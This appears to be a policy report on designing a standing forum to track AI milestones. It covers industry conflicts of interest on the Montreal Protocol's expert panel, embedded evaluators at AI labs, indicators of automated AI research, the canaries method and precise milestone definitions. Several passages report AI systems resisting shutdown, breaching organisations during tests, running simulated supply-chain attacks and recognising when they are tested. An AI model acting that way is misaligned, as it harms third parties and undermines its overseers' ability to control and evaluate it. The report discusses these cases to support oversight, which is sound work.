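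The published declarations show that some members have close ties to the industries they assess. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members* lists a co-chair who is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese manufacturer of HCFCs and HFCs, two groups of chemicals that the treaty controls. AGC pays for his participation. Another member develops respiratory medicines at AstraZeneca and advises the committee on switching to more environmentally friendly inhalers. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Foams TOC Members* lists a co-chair from Trane Technologies and members from Dow, Kingspan and Huntsman. People from industry are less prominent in the leadership of TEAP itself. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members*, its three co-chairs in the declarations that ran to the end of 2025 were an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, an independent consultant and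 a hospital physician.

Disclosure also depends on someone reading the forms. A sustainability manager at Huntsman advised the company on the gases used to make polyurethane foam, and Huntsman paid for her work on the foams committee. But she stated in her January 2025 declaration that she was not employed by any organisation with an interest in the committee's subject. This may have been a clerical error, since the same form names her employer and describes her job. The secretariat published the form without correcting it, and a reader who looked only at the answer about employment would have missed the connection.

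TEAP's admirers say industry's knowledge made its advice practical. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, compares TEAP with the IPCC, which used the same approach to assess ways of cutting greenhouse gases as it used for atmospheric science. The article calls the IPCC's results broad, vague and disconnected from practical problems, and recommends enlisting industry expertise as the Montreal Protocol did. TEAP's advice also reached governments directly, without political editing, according to the *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023).

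The decision to phase out HCFCs sooner shows what such advice can achieve. HCFCs had replaced the more damaging CFCs in many products but also deplete ozone. TEAP's 2006 assessment found that most uses of HCFCs already had cost-effective, less harmful alternatives, and in September 2007 the parties agreed to the earlier phase-out.

According to the IPCC's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*, evaluations found that the wider phase-out was faster and cheaper than negotiators had expected. Some of those evaluations came from the Protocol's own economic committee, so they are not entirely independent. The treaty also helped TEAP, because its deadlines gave companies a reason to develop substitutes and a market in which to sell them.

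### The dispute over methyl bromide

Methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil, was a harder test. Developed countries were due to stop using it in 2005, except for "critical uses" that had no feasible alternative. A technical committee under TEAP assessed governments' requests for exemptions. The United States wanted large exemptions for its growers, who had a lot to lose. In 2003 the committee declined to rule on some claims that no alternatives existed, and the parties could not agree on what to allow.

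Critics attributed part of the experts' disagreement to their ties to the methyl bromide industry. At an extraordinary meeting in March 2004, the parties ordered a review of the committee's working procedures (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Status of discussions on the issues before the ad hoc working group*, 2004). In its background paper for the review, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat counted 39 members, 11 of whom had served for ten years or more, and asked governments to consider how long members should serve. It also described the existing conflict-of-interest rule, which required anyone who had helped to prepare a request, or who had a financial or professional interest in the result, to withdraw from all discussion of it.

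American officials attacked the committee from the other side. They called its conclusions "arbitrary" at a meeting in Prague that November, according to an account by David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, which the Pesticide Action Network published. The parties accepted the committee's recommendations but agreed to consider larger exemptions for 2006. Doniger's organisation obtained government data showing that US use had fallen to 7,674 metric tons in 2002, a figure the exemptions would nearly double.

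These critics had their own interests, so complaints from both sides do not prove that the committee was biased. The complaints do show that an industry's cooperation depends on what the advice will cost it. Companies that could sell substitutes for CFCs had a commercial reason to help TEAP find them, while producers of methyl bromide stood to lose their market if the experts found an alternative.

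Judging AI milestones would often resemble the methyl bromide case. A company that builds a frontier model may want a forum to confirm an impressive new ability, because the announcement would attract customers and investors, but may resist a finding that the model has crossed a dangerous threshold. TEAP usually judges whether a whole industry can replace a chemical, so the consequences are spread across many firms. A forum's decision about a frontier model could affect just one company, so the forum would need stricter recusal rules than TEAP's.

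### What companies know that a forum does not

Even well-chosen members can assess only what they have access to, and the world's most capable model may be one that its developer uses internally but has not released. A forum that tested only public models would sometimes announce a milestone months after a company had reached it. Internal use also creates its own risks, because AI agents inside a company may have access to its source code and research systems.

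Companies do not have to publish how much computing power they used to train a model, and some regard it as a trade secret. Outsiders can estimate the figure from hardware and published details, but a forum that used these estimates to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold would need to know how large the error might be.

Internal incidents are even harder to track. The July attack became public because Hugging Face, the victim, reported it. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If an agent breaks a rule without harming anyone outside the company, outsiders may never learn of it. A forum that counted only public incidents could mistake a company's greater openness for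 a worsening safety record.

### Access by consent and by law

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily let METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report and see their "chain of thought", the reasoning text that a model produces before it answers. METR also reviewed non-public evidence and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but they had no editorial control over the report itself.

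Even with that access, METR criticised Anthropic in May 2026. It reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI doing AI research, and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had cited a survey of how people used its model. METR thought the survey gave little information about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. A forum could use reviews like this one, which let outsiders see weaknesses in an argument even when some of the evidence is confidential.

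According to its *Featured Research*, METR does not accept payment for such work, although AI companies have given it tokens (the units in which they meter use) and access to models. This protects its income from companies that dislike its findings, but it still depends on them for access, which they can withdraw.

Laws can make some disclosures compulsory. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days, and to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. But the act defines incidents narrowly. Its loss-of-control category covers only cases that cause death or bodily injury, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify.

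The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also report serious incidents.

These reports go to governments, which have to protect confidential business information. A standing forum would need a law or an agreement allowing officials to share the details with it. Without one, it could work from summaries with the companies' names removed. Those would be enough to track the number of incidents over time, but not to judge whether a particular model had reached a milestone.

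### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies can also let outsiders work inside them for months. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Such evaluators could follow a model through its training and talk to the people who built it, whereas an ordinary outside tester might get only a short time with a nearly finished model.

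Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting company. The two already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic said it would pay for the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that those embedded in an AI company should have no other significant business with it. Accenture did not meet that condition, and it could lose more than the evaluation contract if its findings angered Anthropic.

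METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on October 15, is stronger. Six METR employees received desks, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. They cannot see customer data or privileged conversations with lawyers. Anthropic also withholds the design of its models, which it fears could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it generally tries to share design details when there is a strong enough reason.

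METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company cannot veto it. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it fixed in advance, and METR may tell the public if it considers them excessive. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A forum that used these reports would need to know which terms applied, because an evaluator's silence could mean either that it found nothing alarming or that it could not publish its findings.

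Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because banks get larger, rotating teams and examiners have decades of practice. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicted that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed.

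OpenAI's preparations ran into trouble in October, when it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, embedded evaluators learn less if employees think they could be fired for talking to them.

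On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Each organisation gets the access that OpenAI considers necessary for its evaluation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that these terms fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

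Apollo's publication terms at OpenAI are also more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so a forum would at least know where the gaps are.

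Full access would not answer every question, because researchers are still learning how to evaluate AI. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results were very difficult to generalize beyond the specific settings of the tests.

Embedded evaluators could be a better source of information for a standing forum than company employees on its panel, because the evaluators would see much of the same evidence without working for the company. The forum would still depend on a handful of small organisations. METR, for example, has investigated OpenAI's July incident, reviewed Anthropic's risk report and now works inside both companies. A forum that relied heavily on METR would need other evaluators to check METR's conclusions, and a way to continue its work if a company ended its arrangement with METR.

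### Money that lasts

The One Hundred Year Study on AI, the Stanford programme that grew out of the 2008–09 AAAI panel, has tried to secure its future with an endowment. It has been preparing reports since December 2014 and is meant to continue for at least a century. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) explains that a standing committee oversees the programme and appoints a new study panel about every five years.

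The organisers had expected to spend several years preparing the first study, but within months AI was attracting so much public interest that they sped up the work. They recruited a panel of 17 people from universities, industry and other fields, and published the report in September 2016. Grosz and Stone admit that the rush left the panel less diverse than they wanted. The report focused on life in North American cities up to 2030, partly because there was no time to study the rest of the world properly.

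A second report followed in 2021, so the next would be due around 2026 on the usual five-year schedule. Views in the field can change a lot in that time. In 2018, Grosz and Stone wrote that general-purpose AI remained "science fiction". By 2024, Horvitz and colleagues, including Stone, were asking researchers to plan for a possible irrevocable loss of human control over AI.

The programme's founders dealt with the long gaps by starting the AI Index, which tracks the volume of AI activity, technical progress and effects on society every year. A similar division of labour would suit a standing forum, with a small permanent staff collecting figures continuously and larger panels meeting less often to interpret them. An endowment can keep the staff employed when politicians lose interest, but it doesn't oblige governments to read their work.

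The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members independent advice on science and technology, but Congress also controlled the office's budget. The office's board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. Its staff wrote about 750 reports over two decades.

After Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994, they looked for savings in Congress's own spending and stopped funding the office, which cost roughly $22 million a year. It closed in September 1995. Critics had complained that its reports took too long to be useful in debates over legislation and overlapped with the work of other agencies. Some conservatives also considered it biased, especially after its sceptical reports on President Ronald Reagan's plans for missile defence. Congress never repealed the law that created the office.

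TEAP spreads its costs more widely. Some members' employers pay for their participation, the Ozone Secretariat covers travel for many others, and a few experts pay their own expenses. No single payer could end its work as Congress ended the Office of Technology Assessment, and the treaty requires the parties to keep commissioning expert advice. The weakness is that the paying employers include AGC and Trane. A forum on AI could avoid relying on company money by taking multi-year funding from several governments and foundations, none of which would give enough to close the forum by withdrawing. This would cost more than using company engineers whose employers pay their expenses, and the forum would still have to publish quickly enough to avoid the complaints about slowness that helped to end the Office of Technology Assessment.

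## Choosing what to track

A forum has to choose what to track because developers, research groups and statistical offices publish far more figures than a small staff could check. Some of these figures also go out of date quickly. Tests meant to stay difficult for years now stop being useful within months because the best systems score too high on them, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The figures a forum could track fall into five groups: inputs, abilities, AI's share of AI research, safety properties, and use and effects.

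### Five groups of indicators

Inputs are the computing power, chips and money that go into AI. In September 2026, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, put Colossus 2 first among those in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Companies can't easily hide a site of that size, but the ranking doesn't show whether they use it to train new models, run experiments or answer customers' questions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report how they divide their computing power among such activities.

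METR measures models' abilities by time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more with 50% success, and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. A model's time horizon also leaves out improvements people can add later. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) recommends estimating how much a model improves when users give it more computing power at the time of use or build better software around it. A forum that tests a model only at release could miss a threshold the model crosses six months later.

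Anthropic has an index that tracks AI's share of its AI research. The company reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic uses its own models to make the ratings.

Safety properties include whether people can monitor a model's reasoning, whether safeguards hold, and how often incidents happen. It is hard to find one series that covers all of these, but Britain's AI Security Institute has run the same simulated test on successive OpenAI models, recording how often each one attacked off-limits software that other programs rely on, without being asked to. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).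 The institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the result reflects the model's own tendencies, not the behaviour of the product that customers use. Such tests may understate the problem, because frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as Chan and colleagues point out.

One source of data on AI's use and effects is the US Census Bureau, which asks firms whether they use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share that do rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. This figure counts a firm that uses AI occasionally the same as one that has reorganised its business around it, and it does not cover harms. Developers' usage data are more detailed. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, found that Claude succeeds less often at tasks that would take a person longer, but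 its data cover only Anthropic's users.

### Leading and lagging indicators

An indicator can change before the event a forum cares about (a leading indicator) or after it (a lagging indicator). Companies usually buy chips before they train a model, and the model usually has an ability before many people use it or are harmed by it. Inputs such as chip purchases therefore provide the longest notice but give little idea of which abilities will follow. Data on harms are more specific, but they exist only after somebody has been hurt.

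The same measure can lead one event and lag another. Chan and colleagues call scores on AI research tests a leading indicator of automation, because a model has to be able to do research before a company can hand research over to it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calls the same scores lagging proxies. The disagreement is partly about which event the scores are compared with. A test score usually comes before a company reorganises its research, but after the training that gave the model the ability. A security incident also comes too late for its victim but may give notice of a worse one.

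A forum could pair leading indicators with lagging ones. A rise in a leading indicator would be a reason to look more closely, and a lagging indicator would later show whether the warning was useful. For instance, if data-centre capacity doubled but AI abilities did not improve, the forum should give capacity less weight next time.

### The canaries method

Projects to track AI progress existed well before 2021, but *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) argued that none had a systematic way to decide which signs of progress mattered most. The paper proposed a method for finding "canaries", early-warning milestones whose arrival would signal that a more consequential ability may soon follow. The term comes from the birds that coal miners used to detect unsafe air.

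The method starts from an event that people want to anticipate. Cremer and Whittlestone chose high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI that performs as well as an average adult on the main cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. Experts then name the abilities that AI would need to reach that level.

*Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 workshop paper by Cremer and Whittlestone, describes how they did this with 25 experts. Nine worked on machine learning, and others came from fields such as psychology, neuroscience and philosophy. The interviewers asked about the biggest limitations of deep learning, because researchers know the faults of their everyday methods better than they know the route to a distant goal. They turned the answers into a list of more than thirty missing abilities.

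Next, the experts draw the dependencies between these abilities as a graph. An arrow from one ability to another means that progress on the first makes progress on the second more likely, but doesn't guarantee it. Groups with mixed expertise each draw a graph, then combine the parts they agree on and discuss the remaining disputes before voting on them.

Finally, the experts look for abilities with many outgoing arrows, since progress on one could unlock several others. In the 2021 version of the method, they can also choose a bottleneck, an ability that is the only way to reach an important later one.

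A small graph shows how this works. It uses six abilities from Cremer and Whittlestone's list and five of the arrows they suggested:

- Abstract representation → flexible memory
- Abstract representation → concept formation
- Flexible memory → continual learning
- Flexible memory → reinterpretation of old data
- Flexible memory → analogical reasoning

Flexible memory means storing knowledge so that a system can retrieve and update it. Flexible memory has three outgoing arrows, one more than abstract representation, so it becomes the early-warning milestone.

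Suppose one expert disputes the last arrow, which Cremer and Whittlestone drew because a system has to retrieve earlier observations before it can compare them. The expert argues that a system can compare two things when both are in front of it, so analogical reasoning depends directly on abstract representation. If the group votes to start the arrow at abstract representation instead, the choice of what to track changes.

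| Ability | Outgoing arrows before | Outgoing arrows after | All later abilities before | All later abilities after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract representation | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Flexible memory | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Each of the other four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Abstract representation now has the most outgoing arrows. If the group had deleted the arrow without replacing it, abstract representation and flexible memory would have tied at two each. The result also depends on the counting rule. Abstract representation leads to all five other abilities, directly or through flexible memory, so a group that counted every later ability would have chosen it from the start. A group looking for bottlenecks could still choose flexible memory after the vote, because it remains the only route to continual learning and reinterpretation. A forum should therefore choose its counting rule before anyone draws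 the graph, and publish the disputed arrows with the result.

The method has been tried only once, and only in part. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the full graph themselves and presented it as one of many possible versions. In 2020 they chose symbol-like representations and flexible memory from it as candidates. In 2021, using the same interviews, they added the ability to reason about things not visible in a scene.

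The list of missing abilities has also become dated. It included grammar, reading comprehension and answering questions about images, which current models do well. The graph implied that these advances would follow progress on representation, but it is hard to tell whether they did because the trial did not include a test for it. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested developing such tests in later work.

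They would rather watch too many candidates than miss an important one, so they recommended a low bar for calling something a canary. This makes sense for a watch list, where a mistake wastes some staff time, but a public warning needs stronger evidence. They also saw a risk that a good map of the abilities AI lacks could help researchers build them faster. A correct warning may also be of little use if the more dangerous ability follows within weeks.

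Experiments could supply some of the missing evidence. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports forecasts of when abilities emerge during training. It argues that anyone claiming to have an early warning should state how far ahead it comes and limit its rate of false alarms. They should also test it on training runs where the ability cannot appear because researchers have removed something it needs. If the signal appears in those runs too, it does not predict the ability.

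This is a much stricter standard than a vote among experts, but few forums could meet it for the abilities that worry governments. The paper's main example of a known precursor is for induction heads, which are small mechanisms inside language models. Most abilities of concern have no known precursor, and a frontier developer usually has only one full-scale training run to study. For now, a forum can use an expert graph to help decide where to look, but it needs measurements to show that something has changed.

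### The warning signs from the Capitol meeting

About 80 people attended the September 2025 meeting in the US Capitol, and many doubted that existing benchmarks measured what mattered for national security. The Federation of American Scientists drew three possible thresholds from the discussion:

- AI automates a significant part of research and development.
- AI works autonomously over long periods.
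- AI contributes meaningfully to military or strategic decisions.

Participants also wanted governments to watch for an increase in bioweapons activity, and some warned that AI systems might deceive people or avoid shutdown to keep pursuing a goal.

Evidence from 2026 bears most directly on long autonomous work. A briefing paper for the meeting put the leading systems' time horizon at just over two hours of human software work, and the following May METR put it at at least 16 hours. The July attack on Hugging Face and the UN panel's finding that some systems had resisted shutdown also provide new evidence about behaviour.

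Participants raised an increase in bioweapons activity, but the evidence on biology concerns what a model could do. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Governments would be more likely than AI developers to detect an increase in actual attempts. Strategic decision-making is similarly hard to follow from outside, because armed forces rarely publish how they use AI.

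The Federation of American Scientists also described a disagreement that affects which indicators to choose. People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly want to track the most capable models. Others expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, and think a country's success will depend on how well it adopts systems that are merely good enough. China's "AI Plus" strategy, for example, aims for 90% adoption across the economy by 2030. A forum that tracked only frontier abilities would in effect side with the first group.

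### AI's share of AI research

Automated research is the hardest of the Capitol thresholds to measure, and it could also affect how soon AI reaches all the others. If AI systems help build better AI systems, progress could speed up while people's understanding of the work declines. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap by producing more work than people can review, or narrow it by providing better review tools.

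AI researchers disagree about what would show that such a change had begun. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewees mentioned coding ability eight times, demonstrations of autonomous research five times and large productivity gains three times. Two said a company's decision to keep its best models for its own research would be a key milestone.

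Anthropic's 26% depends on the meaning of "leads". The company uses a scale from Epoch AI, on which AI leads a task if it completes most of it from a high-level request while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". More than 90% of the work reached at least the lower level, "AI collaborates". Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition does not require the supervisor to understand the result. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looked at raw code any more.

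The share of code written by AI is simpler to count but harder to interpret. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each reported that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Anthropic's figure at 80%, while a headline in The Decoder puts it at over 90%. Even an exact figure would measure code by length, so a long routine test would count for more than a short but important new algorithm.

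MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports an independent study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Coding activity is therefore a poor measure of finished work, at least among the developers they studied, who may not resemble those at a frontier laboratory.

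Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few for a general conclusion. The results are also compatible with Anthropic's index, because a model that "leads" a task still has a human to correct it. But they are evidence against treating the 26% as work that AI could do alone.

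According to OpenAI figures reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company's agents succeeded at some tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but over half of those successes still needed human intervention.

To check Anthropic's index, a forum would need the full list of tasks behind it and the rule for weighting them. If every task counted equally, a company could raise its score by splitting an automated job into ten small ones. The forum would then need outside experts to rate a random sample of tasks from the original records without seeing how Anthropic's models rated them. The sample need not be huge. For a share *p* and a sample of *n* tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a share of 26% and 400 tasks, that is roughly four percentage points, although disagreements between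 raters would add to it. METR's staff inside Anthropic have the kind of access this would require.

A forum would also want measures that should move with the index. If AI is taking over research, companies may spend more on computing power relative to salaries, employ fewer researchers for the same output, or shift computing power towards running models internally. Chan and colleagues include all three in their 14 proposed metrics. Each could change for other reasons, such as a rise in chip prices, but if the index rose while none of them changed, there would be reason to doubt it. Chan and colleagues also propose tracking defects in AI-produced work, grouped by how closely people had reviewed it.

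Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish industry totals. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and calls for laws requiring companies to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with protection for whistleblowers.

To check whether people still understand the work, Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which researchers explain a piece of their work to independent auditors without help from AI. They calculate that a pilot would need at least 22 audits. If 10% of audits would end in failure, a pilot of that size would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, since 0.9<sup>22</sup> is about 10%. The pilot would take two auditors about three months and use roughly 150 hours of the company's time.

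No company has yet tried these audits, and a run of passes could mean either that staff understood their work or that the audit was too easy. But a failed audit would stop the work until the team fixed the problem, whereas neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its automation measures would trigger limits.

### Present harms

A forum that focuses mostly on frontier abilities may neglect people whom AI already affects. Some participants in the Capitol discussion thought AGI was too distant or too incoherent an idea to deserve sustained attention from policymakers. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that a mistaken map of milestones could distract from more important issues. Current effects are also hard to measure because, as Stanford HAI warns, the data infrastructure for tracking AI's impact is struggling to keep up with the technology.

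The usual argument for tracking abilities is that it helps to prevent harm. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that public institutions monitor abilities to detect when new kinds of harm, dependency or delegation become plausible. The canaries method can also start from a harm. In Cremer and Whittlestone's example of voter manipulation, researchers would interview people who run online political campaigns about what still limits their influence. One answer might be that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language experts could then work out which advances would make bots more convincing, and regulators could watch for those advances.

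This reply is persuasive for harms that depend on a future ability. It does little for people whom existing systems have treated unfairly, or whose languages today's models handle badly. They need someone to collect data on what deployed systems are doing, which a graph of future abilities won't show. A forum could protect that work by giving it separate staff and a fixed share of the budget, so that a dramatic new model doesn't take up everyone's time.

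The people affected could also help choose which events the forum tries to anticipate. Cremer and Whittlestone's method starts after those events have been chosen, and they suggest involving citizens in choosing them. A panel of AI researchers might choose automated research, while teachers or call-centre workers might choose the loss of their jobs, and the two groups would then track different early-warning milestones.

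## Writing a milestone that can be judged true or false

A forum has to describe each milestone precisely enough that people can agree on whether it has been reached. Even AGI, the best-known milestone in the field, has no agreed definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several types of definition. The claim held under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those that rank systems by levels of ability, adapt human psychological tests, or measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under definitions based on economic value, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

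Aguilera Briones was the only scorer and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so newer models could change some of these verdicts. But the definitions led to different verdicts on the same systems with the same evidence, and better measurements alone would not have resolved those differences.

### The parts of a definition

A usable milestone definition has eight parts: the ability, the tasks that represent it, the people the system is compared with, the success rate, the cost and time allowed, the help permitted, the evidence required, and who decides. If any part is missing, two careful judges can disagree about whether the milestone was met.

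Suppose a forum wants to know when AI can translate as well as a professional. No test can cover every kind of translation, so the forum has to choose tasks, such as translating 200 English hospital leaflets into Swahili. A system could do well on leaflets and badly on novels, so the milestone should specify leaflets.

"A professional" is still too vague for a comparison group, because a newly qualified translator and one with twenty years in hospitals would set different standards. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares systems only with adults who have the relevant skill. It would measure English writing against people who are literate and fluent in English, which is a harder test than a comparison with all adults. The success rate also needs a unit. A system that gets 95% of sentences right will get two or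 three wrong in an average leaflet of 50 sentences, and these could include the sentence that gives the dose.

Limits on cost and time separate an ability that people can use from one that exists only in a demonstration. The rule about human help matters because the result is partly human if a person chooses from ten versions the system produced or an editor corrects its work.

The evidence has to rule out memorised answers. Companies sometimes train models on material very close to a test, so *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) recommends rephrasing the questions or replacing them with similar ones. The forum must also decide whether passing a test is enough or whether the system must be in use. Morris and colleagues would call a system AGI based on what it could do, even if no one had deployed it, because legal and ethical obstacles can delay deployment. A forum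 concerned about job losses might reasonably want evidence of actual use.

Aguilera Briones recommends recording who wrote a definition, what they stand to gain from it, who certifies the results, whether outsiders can check them, and who may revise the definition later. A company's definition is less suitable as a public standard if the company would profit from a particular verdict, though that alone doesn't make the definition wrong.

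### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman said it was plausible that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by the following September, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached this goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

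The two wordings may set different standards. Altman compared the system to an intern, but the later definition refers to the time a skilled researcher would need. A job that takes an expert three days might take an intern three weeks, or be too hard for an intern.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had completed the tasks its researchers gave them, and excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, although over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. Those tasks are also shorter than "a few days". Researchers decide what to give an agent, so the figures could partly reflect their skill in choosing suitable work.

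OpenAI's claim could still be true. Its definition allows human direction, and a system that finished only one in five suitable tasks could still be described as one that "can" do them. A supporter and a sceptic could therefore disagree about the claim without either making a mistake. The table shows which parts are missing from the claim and one way to supply them.

| Part | OpenAI's announcement | A completed version |
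|---|---|---|
| Ability | Carry out well-defined research tasks | Take a machine-learning question from a written brief to a result that another researcher can reproduce |
| Tasks | No fixed set | 100 unpublished tasks, chosen at random from a pool by researchers outside the company |
| Comparison group | "A skilled researcher" | Researchers with two to four years' experience, who needed two to five working days for each task in a trial |
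| Success rate | None | At least 70 of the 100 tasks |
| Cost and time | None | Five days and $3,000 of AI use per task, plus the same computing budget for experiments as the researchers had |
| Help permitted | "Human direction" | Answers to at most three questions from the system, with no other corrections |
| Evidence | The company's own measurements | Complete logs and code, and a successful rerun of the main result |
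| Who decides | OpenAI | Two reviewers with no stake in the company or its rivals, who use a checklist from before the test; a third reviewer settles disagreements |

Suppose a system finishes 72 of the tasks, but in five of them a researcher steps in to fix a bug. Under OpenAI's wording, people could argue about whether the researcher was directing the system or rescuing it. Under the completed version, those five tasks count as failures, so the total is 67 and the system misses the milestone.

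The numbers are illustrative. The spending limit is about five days of AI use for OpenAI's median researcher, who was using more than $600 a day by mid-August. Another forum could set the pass mark at 50 or 90, as long as it did so before the test.

It would also need a rule about repeated attempts. A system that succeeds at 65% of such tasks in the long run has about a 17% chance of getting 70 or more out of 100 by luck. If its developer can take the test three times with fresh tasks and report the best result, the chance rises to over 40%. The forum could allow one official attempt every six months, or require the developer to publish every attempt.

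This precision takes a lot of work. The trial alone takes between 200 and 500 working days if one researcher tries each task. Tasks from outside OpenAI would also miss some of what its agents do well, such as troubleshooting the company's own research infrastructure. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI could draw a random sample of tasks from the company's records, though they would have to remove any the model had already seen. Even then, the test would cover only well-defined tasks. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, so a system could reach this milestone without being able to choose a good research question.

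### Levels, scores and profiles

AGI is a much broader milestone than a research intern, so researchers have tried to divide it into smaller parts. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine existing definitions and arrived at six principles. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, and should cover both the range of tasks and the quality of the work. It should include cognitive tasks and the ability to learn new ones, but not require physical skills. It should judge what a system could do, whether or not it has been deployed. It should also use tasks that people value in real life and describe a path with several stages.

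Their ladder has these levels above "No AI":

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
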